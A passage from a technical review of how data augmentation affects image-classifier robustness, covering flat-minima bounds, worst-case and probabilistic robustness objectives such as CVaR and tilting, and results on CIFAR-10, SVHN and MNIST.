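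*PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations* instead assumes a linear causal model, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. An intervention changes some of these relationships. The paper derives conditions under which features that are approximately stable across the training interventions remain so across a larger collection of unseen ones. Such assumptions are much stronger than the assumption that a transformation preserves the label, and they cannot be checked directly from a set of photographs.

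### The flat-minima analysis

Yoo and Yoon take a different approach in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (AAAI 2026), asking when augmentation leads to flat minima. A minimum is a setting of a network's parameters at which no small change lowers the loss. It is flat if small changes don't raise the loss much either. Flat minima often go along with better generalisation.

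Their condition is that augmentation can produce every small change to the original image:

$$p(x+\delta \mid x) > 0 \quad \text{for all } \lVert\delta\rVert \le \gamma$$

Here $p$ is the probability density of the augmented copies of image $x$, and $\gamma$ is the radius of the region around $x$ that they fill. The argument from this condition to robustness has three steps:

1. For small changes, altering the pixels can have the same effect on the network's output as altering its parameters. The proof treats the network as linear near its current parameters.
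2. If the network has zero loss on every copy within the radius, its loss also stays at zero when its parameters change slightly, so it is at a flat minimum.
3. An earlier theorem gives a tighter bound on the error on new data for flatter minima.

The final bound has the form

$$\text{loss on new data} < \text{loss on augmented training data} + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Div} + C(\gamma)$$

The term $C(\gamma)$ shrinks as the radius grows. Div measures how much the original and new data distributions differ, and half of Div ranges from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they do not overlap. Augmentation does not reduce Div. Clear and heavily fogged photographs hardly overlap, so half of Div is close to 1 for fog, and the bound does not rule out the network being wrong on every image.

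The guarantee also weakens considerably in the step from pixels to parameters. An earlier version of *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* reports measurements of the relevant constants on CIFAR-100. By these figures, the radius of the guaranteed flat region in parameter space is about 260 times smaller than that of the filled region in pixel space. The theorem about flatness is weak as well, because it compares the least flat solutions with and without augmentation, and training may find neither.

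Another recent bound, from *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026), limits how far the loss on new, untransformed images can exceed the training loss under average-case augmentation. Larger transformations can help by making the learned parameters depend less on individual training images. However, they also move the training data further from the original images and make the result more sensitive to which transformations were sampled during training. Moderate strengths give the best balance, which agrees with the experiments on hardness. The bound does not cover unseen transformations.

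### How well the flatness condition predicts robustness

Yoo and Yoon tested five random augmentations, measuring for each how many augmented copies stay close to the original in pixel space, how flat the trained network's minimum is, and how many errors the network makes on corrupted images. StyleAug repaints images in random styles. CIFAR-10-C-bar contains corruptions chosen to look different from those in CIFAR-10-C.

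| Training | CIFAR-10 copies within distance 0.5 | Flatness measures improved, out of 6 | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-10-C-bar error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | 30.5% | 31.4% |
| AugMix | 9.6% | 6 | 15.2% | 20.3% |
| RandAugment | 3.9% | 6 | 19.7% | 20.6% |
| PixMix | 0.15% | 6 | 10.6% | 14.6% |
| DeepAugment | 0.01% | 3 | 31.9% | 36.8% |
| StyleAug | almost none | 2 | 30.5% | 36.6% |

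Training with the three methods that produce some copies close to the original led to flatter minima and far fewer errors. DeepAugment and StyleAug produce almost no such copies and did not help. On ImageNet, where DeepAugment produces nearby copies, it lowered the error on common corruptions from 69.4% to 56.7%, the largest reduction in the comparison.

However, the amount of nearby data does not predict which method works best. PixMix had the lowest error on CIFAR-10-C with far fewer nearby copies than AugMix. On ImageNet, AugMix had the most nearby copies but lowered the error by only 0.03 points.

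Damage to the images could explain some of the failures. In the earlier version, DeepAugment's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80.9%, compared with 90.3% for ordinary training, and StyleAug's on CIFAR-100 was 38.8%, compared with 64.8%. These networks were less accurate even on clean images, so their errors on corrupted ones may not come from a lack of nearby copies.

The measurements also don't establish the theorem's condition, which requires copies in every direction around the image. A rotation with a shift has three parameters, so its copies lie on a three-dimensional surface within the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image and cannot fill a region around the image, however close some of them are. Adding random noise to every pixel meets the condition, but most of the geometric and colour transformations in these experiments do not. The tests therefore support the looser claim that augmentation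 should include mild changes.

In the earlier version, adding AugMix to DeepAugment lowered CIFAR-10-C error from 31.9% to 15.0%, while adding StyleAug lowered it only to 24.8%. Yoo and Yoon attribute the difference to AugMix filling the gap near the original images. But AugMix alone already had an error of 15.2%, so combining it with DeepAugment lowered the error by only 0.2 percentage points.

They offer a similar explanation for the weakness of pixel-level adversarial training against common corruptions. They suggest that its changes are so small that the minimum is flat only over a small region. Adding AugMix lowered its CIFAR-10-C error from 24.1% to 15.4%, again about the same as AugMix alone.

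### Training only on the hardest copies

The flatness condition suggests a risk in worst-case augmentation. The hardest copy of an image is usually a strong distortion, so a search that always selects it leaves few training copies near the original. This risk is an inference from Yoo and Yoon's theory. They do not draw this conclusion or test training on the hardest copies alone.

Under worst-of-k, copies near the original could quickly disappear as $k$ grows. Suppose these copies always have a lower loss than those further away. Worst-of-k then keeps a nearby copy only if all $k$ draws are nearby. If 9.6% of random copies are nearby, as with AugMix on CIFAR-10, their share of the kept copies falls to 0.9% for $k=2$ and to less than one in ten billion for $k=10$. The density remains positive, so the condition still formally holds, but the network would never see such a copy in practice.

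Training on only the hardest copies need not make the minimum less flat. The theorem requires a low loss on nearby copies, which is possible without training on them. If the transformation set includes the nearby copies and the search finds the true maximum, the loss on every other copy is at most the loss on the hardest one. The minimum may be less flat if the search is approximate, the loss on the hardest copies stays high, or the set leaves out mild changes.

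Mixing mild random copies into worst-case training would be a precaution that takes little extra computation. Adding only the unchanged images would not satisfy the condition, because each is a single point and the condition requires filling a region, though adding them did raise clean accuracy in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Researchers could test the inference directly by training networks with the same worst-case search, with and without mild copies, and comparing them on unseen corruptions.

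## Can training aim between the average and the worst case?

Training can aim between the average and the worst case by giving hard transformations extra weight without using only the hardest one. Worst-of-k samples k transformations and trains on the one with the highest loss. Four other objectives raise the losses to a power, weight them exponentially, average the worst fraction, or ignore a small fraction. The main experiments apply these objectives to small pixel changes rather than natural transformations. In those experiments, the best-known method improved accuracy on nearly all random changes but gave little protection against the worst ones. No published experiment seems to train with these objectives on natural transformations and then test on unseen ones.

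### One image with ten losses

Suppose a network's loss on one image is 0.2 under each of nine transformations and 5.0 under a tenth, all equally likely. The mean is 0.68 and the maximum is 5.0. The table shows the value of each objective and the share of the gradient's weight on the tenth transformation.

| Objective | Value | Weight on the hard transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.68 | 10% |
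| Loss powers, q = 2 | 1.59 | 74% |
| Loss powers, q = 10 | 3.97 | over 99% |
| Tilting, t = 0.1 | 0.80 | 15% |
| Tilting, t = 1 | 2.77 | 93% |
| Mean of the worst fifth | 2.60 | 50% |
| Maximum after ignoring the worst tenth | 0.20 | 0% |
| Maximum | 5.00 | 100% |

### Powers of the loss

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, raise each loss to a power $q$, average the results and take the $q$-th root:

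$$\left(\mathbb{E}_{T\sim Q}\left[L(T)^q\right]\right)^{1/q}$$

With $q=1$ this is the ordinary mean, and as $q$ grows it approaches the maximum. In the example, the mean of the squared losses is 2.54, so the value for $q=2$ is 1.59.

For large $q$, rare high losses dominate the value, and random draws tend to miss them. Suppose one transformation in a thousand has a loss of 5.0 and the rest have a loss of 0.2. For $q=100$, the true value is 4.67. But about 90% of the time, 100 random draws miss the hard transformation and give an estimate of 0.2.

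Rice and colleagues start with ordinary random draws of transformations and gradually shift towards those with a high loss, drawing each with probability proportional to $L(T)^t$ as $t$ rises from 0 to $q$. They then estimate the objective with the geometric mean of all the sampled losses. The sampler can use gradients, but a version without them also works for transformations that don't vary smoothly. Both versions need many steps per image, so the method is better suited to evaluating a trained network than to training one.

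### Exponential tilting

Exponential tilting replaces the power with an exponential:

$$\frac{1}{t}\ln \mathbb{E}_{T\sim Q}\left[e^{t L(T)}\right]$$

For $t=1$, the mean of the ten exponentials is 15.94, and its logarithm is 2.77. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) notes that the value rises with $t$ and approaches the ordinary mean as $t$ goes to 0. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that the lowest value training can reach also rises with $t$.

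These papers tilt the losses of different training examples, not of different transformations of one image. Li, Beirami and Sanjabi (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, use tilting either to emphasise outliers or, with a negative $t$, to reduce their influence. Robey and colleagues, in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, define a tilted loss over transformations, but warn that its gradient becomes unstable for neural networks when $t$ is large.

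The effect of a fixed $t$ also changes as training progresses. If all ten losses fell to a tenth of their size, the hard transformation's share of the weight at $t=1$ would drop from 93% to 15%. Loss powers do not have this problem, because their weights depend only on the ratios between losses. But a user cannot tell from either $q$ or $t$ how many transformations the network will handle correctly.

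### The mean of the worst fraction

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the mean of the worst fraction $\rho$ of outcomes. The worst fifth of the ten losses consists of 5.0 and one of the 0.2s, so its mean is 2.6. When $\rho$ is 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as $\rho$ approaches 0 it approaches the maximum. An equivalent formula avoids sorting the losses:

$$\text{CVaR}_\rho = \min_{\alpha}\left(\alpha + \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{T\sim Q}\left[\max(L(T)-\alpha,\,0)\right]\right)$$

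The best $\alpha$ is the threshold above which the worst fraction of losses lies. In the example, $\alpha = 0.2$, and only the hard loss exceeds it, by 4.8. Averaged over ten transformations, the excess is 0.48, which gives $0.2 + 0.48/0.2 = 2.6$.

### Ignoring a small fraction

Probabilistic robustness, which Robey and colleagues propose, ignores the worst fraction $\rho$ and takes the maximum of the rest:

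$$\min\left\{u : \Pr_{T\sim Q}\left[L(T) > u\right] \le \rho\right\}$$

Ignoring the worst tenth of the ten losses leaves a maximum of 0.2. If we count errors instead of losses, an image fails only when the network mislabels more than a fraction $\rho$ of its transformed copies. The previous section's rule, which maximises the number of transformations handled well, is similar but applies to the whole dataset instead of each image.

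A small change in $\rho$ can make the objective jump. In the example, it is 0.2 when $\rho$ is 10% but 5.0 when $\rho$ is 9%. At 10%, it would stay at 0.2 even if the hard loss rose from 5 to 50, so the ignored transformations provide no gradient for training.

Robey and colleagues solve this by minimising CVaR, the tightest convex upper bound on their objective. However, this can reverse the objective's effect. In the example, probabilistic robustness at 10% leaves out the hard transformation, whereas minimising CVaR at 10%, which is 5.0, trains only on that transformation.

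The difference matters if some transformations destroy the label. In the earlier example where 5% of transformations turn an image black, probabilistic robustness with $\rho$ at 5% would ignore the black copies. Once the network's loss on the other copies was low, CVaR at 5% would train only on the black ones.

### The training algorithm

For each batch of images, the algorithm works as follows:

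1. Draw $M$ random perturbations of each image and compute their losses.
2. Raise the image's threshold $\alpha$ if more than a fraction $\rho$ of the losses exceed it, and lower it if fewer do.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 for $T$ rounds.
4. Change the network's parameters to reduce the amount by which losses exceed $\alpha$.

Robey and colleagues set $M$ to 20 and found little benefit from more than ten rounds. They chose $\rho$ by validation from values between 0.01 and 4.0.

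A value of $\rho$ above 1 makes no sense as a fraction of perturbations. In the pseudocode, the share of losses above $\alpha$ can never reach such a value, so $\alpha$ keeps falling until it is below every loss. All 20 perturbations then have equal weight, which is average-case augmentation with 20 copies of each image.

Very small values of $\rho$ cause a different problem. With 20 draws, the worst 1% amounts to a fifth of a draw. Under the pseudocode and reported step size, the threshold $\alpha$ rises by 4 when a single loss exceeds it but falls by only 1 when none does. It would therefore spend most rounds above all the losses, and the network would learn nothing in those rounds. This may be why training was unstable for small $\rho$, as Robey and colleagues suspect.

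### What the theory assumes about accuracy

Robey and colleagues prove that, in a simple model with two classes, a linear classifier can be robust to most perturbations with almost no loss of accuracy. The images of each class follow a normal distribution around a centre, and the perturbations are uniformly random changes of total size up to $\varepsilon$.

As in Ford and colleagues' model of noise, a random perturbation moves an image mostly parallel to the boundary between the classes, whereas a worst-case one moves it the full distance $\varepsilon$ towards the boundary. When images have many pixel values $d$, all but a fraction $\rho$ of the perturbations move an image towards the boundary by less than about

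$$v_\rho = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{d}}\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and $\rho$ at 1%, this distance is only 4% of $\varepsilon$. The classifier therefore needs only a small margin, and the extra error above the best clean error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. In the worst case, the extra error does not vanish as $d$ grows.

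This advantage may not carry over to rotations and shifts, which have just three parameters. If their random settings filled a ball, a flat boundary could separate safe settings from harmful ones. Ignoring 1% of the settings would then reduce the required distance from the ball's center to the boundary only to 88% of the radius. Real failures are more scattered, so the calculation shows only that the argument depends on having many dimensions.

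### Results on small pixel changes

Robey and colleagues tested the method on random pixel perturbations. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, each colour value could change by up to 8 of its 255 steps, and on MNIST by up to 30% of the full range. The "99%" column shows the share of images that the network labelled correctly under at least 99 of 100 random perturbations. The last column shows accuracy under a gradient-based search for the worst perturbation.

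| Dataset | Training | Clean | Average over perturbations | 99% of perturbations | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 94.2% | 91.2% | 79.2% | 1.1% |
| | Tilted | 93.2% | 90.0% | 76.5% | 8.9% |
| | Adversarial | 84.4% | 84.2% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| | Probabilistic | 93.8% | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |
| SVHN | Random | 94.7% | 94.4% | 89.9% | 2.1% |
| | Tilted | 91.9% | 91.6% | 85.9% | 18.3% |
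| | Adversarial | 91.2% | 91.3% | 83.8% | 44.9% |
| | Probabilistic | 95.0% | 94.8% | 91.7% | 3.1% |
| MNIST | Random | 99.4% | 99.1% | 97.3% | 5.2% |
| | Tilted | 99.2% | 98.6% | 94.2% | 11.3% |
| | Adversarial | 99.2% | 99.1% | 98.3% | 94.5% |
| | Probabilistic | 99.3% | 99.3% | 98.5% | 26.0% |

On all three datasets, the probabilistic method had the highest accuracy on 99% of perturbations and kept clean accuracy high. On CIFAR-10, it beat random augmentation by 9 points on this measure and the best adversarial method tested by nearly 6. But an attacker could still make it fail on over 99% of CIFAR-10 images and almost 97% of SVHN images.

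The 99% measure is also approximate. An image that fails on 2% of all perturbations, twice the permitted share, would pass the test of 100 draws about 40% of the time.

The random-augmentation baseline looks weak. On CIFAR-10, training on random perturbations gave 91.2% accuracy on those perturbations, compared with 91.3% for ordinary training. Training on a perturbation normally improves accuracy on it, so something may have been wrong with this baseline. The probabilistic method also used 20 perturbations of each image per update, but it was not compared with random augmentation that averages over 20. Some of the method's advantage may come from the extra copies rather than from giving hard ones more weight.

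### Which tolerance worked best?

Robey and colleagues report that lowering $\rho$ improved worst-case accuracy but reduced clean accuracy, as the theory predicts. To their surprise, they also found that larger values of $\rho$ tended to give higher accuracy on most perturbations. They do not say which value produced each result in their main comparison.

Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023), in *It begins with a boundary*, reran the method with four values of $\rho$, averaging three training runs for each. Their CIFAR-10 results were:

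| $\rho$ in training | Clean | 99% of perturbations | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 81.7% | 70.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 88.3% | 78.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 90.0% | 80.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.5 | 90.7% | 81.6% | 2.0% |

Training for the worst 1% gave the lowest accuracy on 99% of perturbations, 12 points below training for the worst half. Worst-case accuracy also did not rise steadily as $\rho$ fell, although it did on MNIST, from 1.7% at $\rho = 0.5$ to 10.8% at $\rho = 0.01$.

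None of these runs came close to the original 88.6% on 99% of perturbations. The original network may have used a $\rho$ of 1 or more, which could explain the gap, since both clean accuracy and accuracy on 99% of perturbations were still rising at $\rho = 0.5$. If so, the best-known result for an intermediate objective would actually come from average-case augmentation with 20 copies. The two studies also selected their final networks differently, which could account for part of the gap.

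### Is it cheaper than adversarial training?

Robey and colleagues say their algorithm takes considerably less computation than adversarial training, but they give no training times for it. Robey repeats the claim in a doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024). The thesis reports 28 seconds per epoch for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 288 seconds for ten-step adversarial training, but gives no time there for the probabilistic method.

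The number of passes through the network does not support the claim. Ten-step adversarial training uses 11 forward and 11 backward passes per image. According to the pseudocode, the probabilistic method with 20 draws and one round uses 20 forward passes and up to 20 backward passes. With ten rounds, it uses 200 forward passes. The forward passes can run in parallel, which could save time on suitable hardware, and using fewer draws would also reduce the computation.

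### When the original image is wrong

Bungert and colleagues point out a flaw in the definition of probabilistic robustness. A network can mislabel an image itself and still have no loss on it, provided that it labels nearly all the perturbed copies correctly. Here is an example with four images and a tolerance of 10%, where 1 means that the image counts as an error:

| Image | Original | Perturbed copies mislabelled | Clean error | Probabilistic error | Corrected version | Worst-case error |
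|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Correct | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | Correct | 20% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | Wrong | 5% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Without image C, the probabilistic error would be zero, even though the network mislabels image D. The objective therefore does not always lie between clean and worst-case error. Bungert and colleagues correct this by taking the larger of the loss on the original image and the probabilistic loss. In practice, they train with CVaR as the probabilistic loss.

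Such images do occur. Nearly all the CIFAR-10 images that a probabilistically trained network mislabelled stayed wrong under all 100 random perturbations, but the network labelled most perturbed copies of some of them correctly. The corrected objective did not clearly reduce the number of these exceptions, which Bungert and colleagues attribute to estimating CVaR from a few samples. The corrected objective also changed clean accuracy and accuracy on 99% of perturbations by less than 1.2 points at every $\rho$ on CIFAR-10.

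They also show that letting $\rho$ shrink to zero does not always produce a worst-case classifier. In their example, images are points on a line. Two nearby points have the label "0" and make up 40% and 20% of the data, and a third point, labelled "1", makes up the other 40%. A classifier can mislabel the 20% point while correctly labelling everything else near the 40% points.

Random perturbations of the first point almost never land exactly on the mislabelled point, so the probabilistic error is 20%, the lowest possible. An attacker can deliberately move the first point there, which raises the worst-case error to 60%, although another classifier keeps it at 20%. The problem disappears if the random perturbations sometimes land on real data points nearby.

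### How much data do intermediate objectives need?

Robey and colleagues also argue that probabilistic robustness can need far fewer training images than worst-case robustness. They prove this for one class of classifiers that they construct, but not for other classes, such as neural networks.

Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, prove that training for a goal between the two can fail. For every tolerance $\rho$, they construct a class of classifiers with a VC dimension of at most 1 that no method can reliably learn if it must return a classifier from that class. For any number of training images, there is a problem that has a perfect classifier but on which the method's error exceeds 1/8 with a probability of at least 1/7. The construction uses uniformly random perturbations, like those in the accuracy proof.

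The difficulty comes from the sudden jump at $\rho$. Raman and colleagues show that a gradual penalty avoids it:

$$\min\left(\frac{\text{share of transformed copies mislabelled}}{\rho},\; 1\right)$$

If the network mislabels 5% of an image's copies and $\rho$ is 10%, the gradual penalty is 0.5. Probabilistic robustness would give 0, worst-case robustness would give 1, and the average would be 0.05. Bungert and colleagues show that the gradual penalty equals CVaR applied to errors instead of losses, so replacing the original objective with CVaR also makes learning easier.

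Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of images needed is of the order of

$$\frac{V}{\rho^2\varepsilon^2}$$

where $V$ is the VC dimension of the original class and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted excess error. Reducing $\rho$ from 10% to 1% therefore raises the bound about a hundredfold. Unlike the guarantee for the shared worst case, this one does not depend on how complicated the transformations are.

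Raman and colleagues prove that minimising the per-example worst case on about the same number of images also gives probabilistic robustness. For example, if some classifier in the class has a worst-case error of 10% and $\varepsilon$ is 2%, the trained classifier mislabels more than a fraction $\rho$ of the transformed copies for at most 12% of new images.

This holds for every probability distribution over the transformation set, so nobody needs to know how common each transformation will be. Training for the worst case can therefore reach an intermediate goal. The result covers natural transformations as well as pixel changes, but only those in the training set. It also assumes that training finds the exact minimum.

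### Natural and unseen transformations

Robey and colleagues leave changes broader than pixel perturbations to future work. One obstacle is that the probabilities of different perturbations are rarely known. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate of risk for this situation. This estimate could help to assess a network, but it does not test whether intermediate training helps with unseen transformations.

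The closest related work applies the idea to whole datasets. Robey describes quantile risk minimisation, which aims for good performance on most new data sources rather than on the average or worst one. The tests include wildlife photographs from iWildCam. The method takes its quantile over data sources, not over transformations of an image, so it does not replace a comparison of the objectives described here.

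If training draws equally from 20 families of transformation, an objective that tolerates failure on 5% of draws lets the network fail on an entire family for every image. The network would then probably also fail on unseen transformations that resemble that family. CVaR would instead concentrate on that family, which could help if its images are recognisable but do harm otherwise.

To test this directly, researchers could draw ten natural transformations of each image and train one network on all ten, another on the worst two and a third on the worst one, then compare their accuracy on unseen families of transformations. All three networks would use the same transformation set and the same number of forward passes to search it, so the comparison would mainly show the effect of giving hard transformations more weight.
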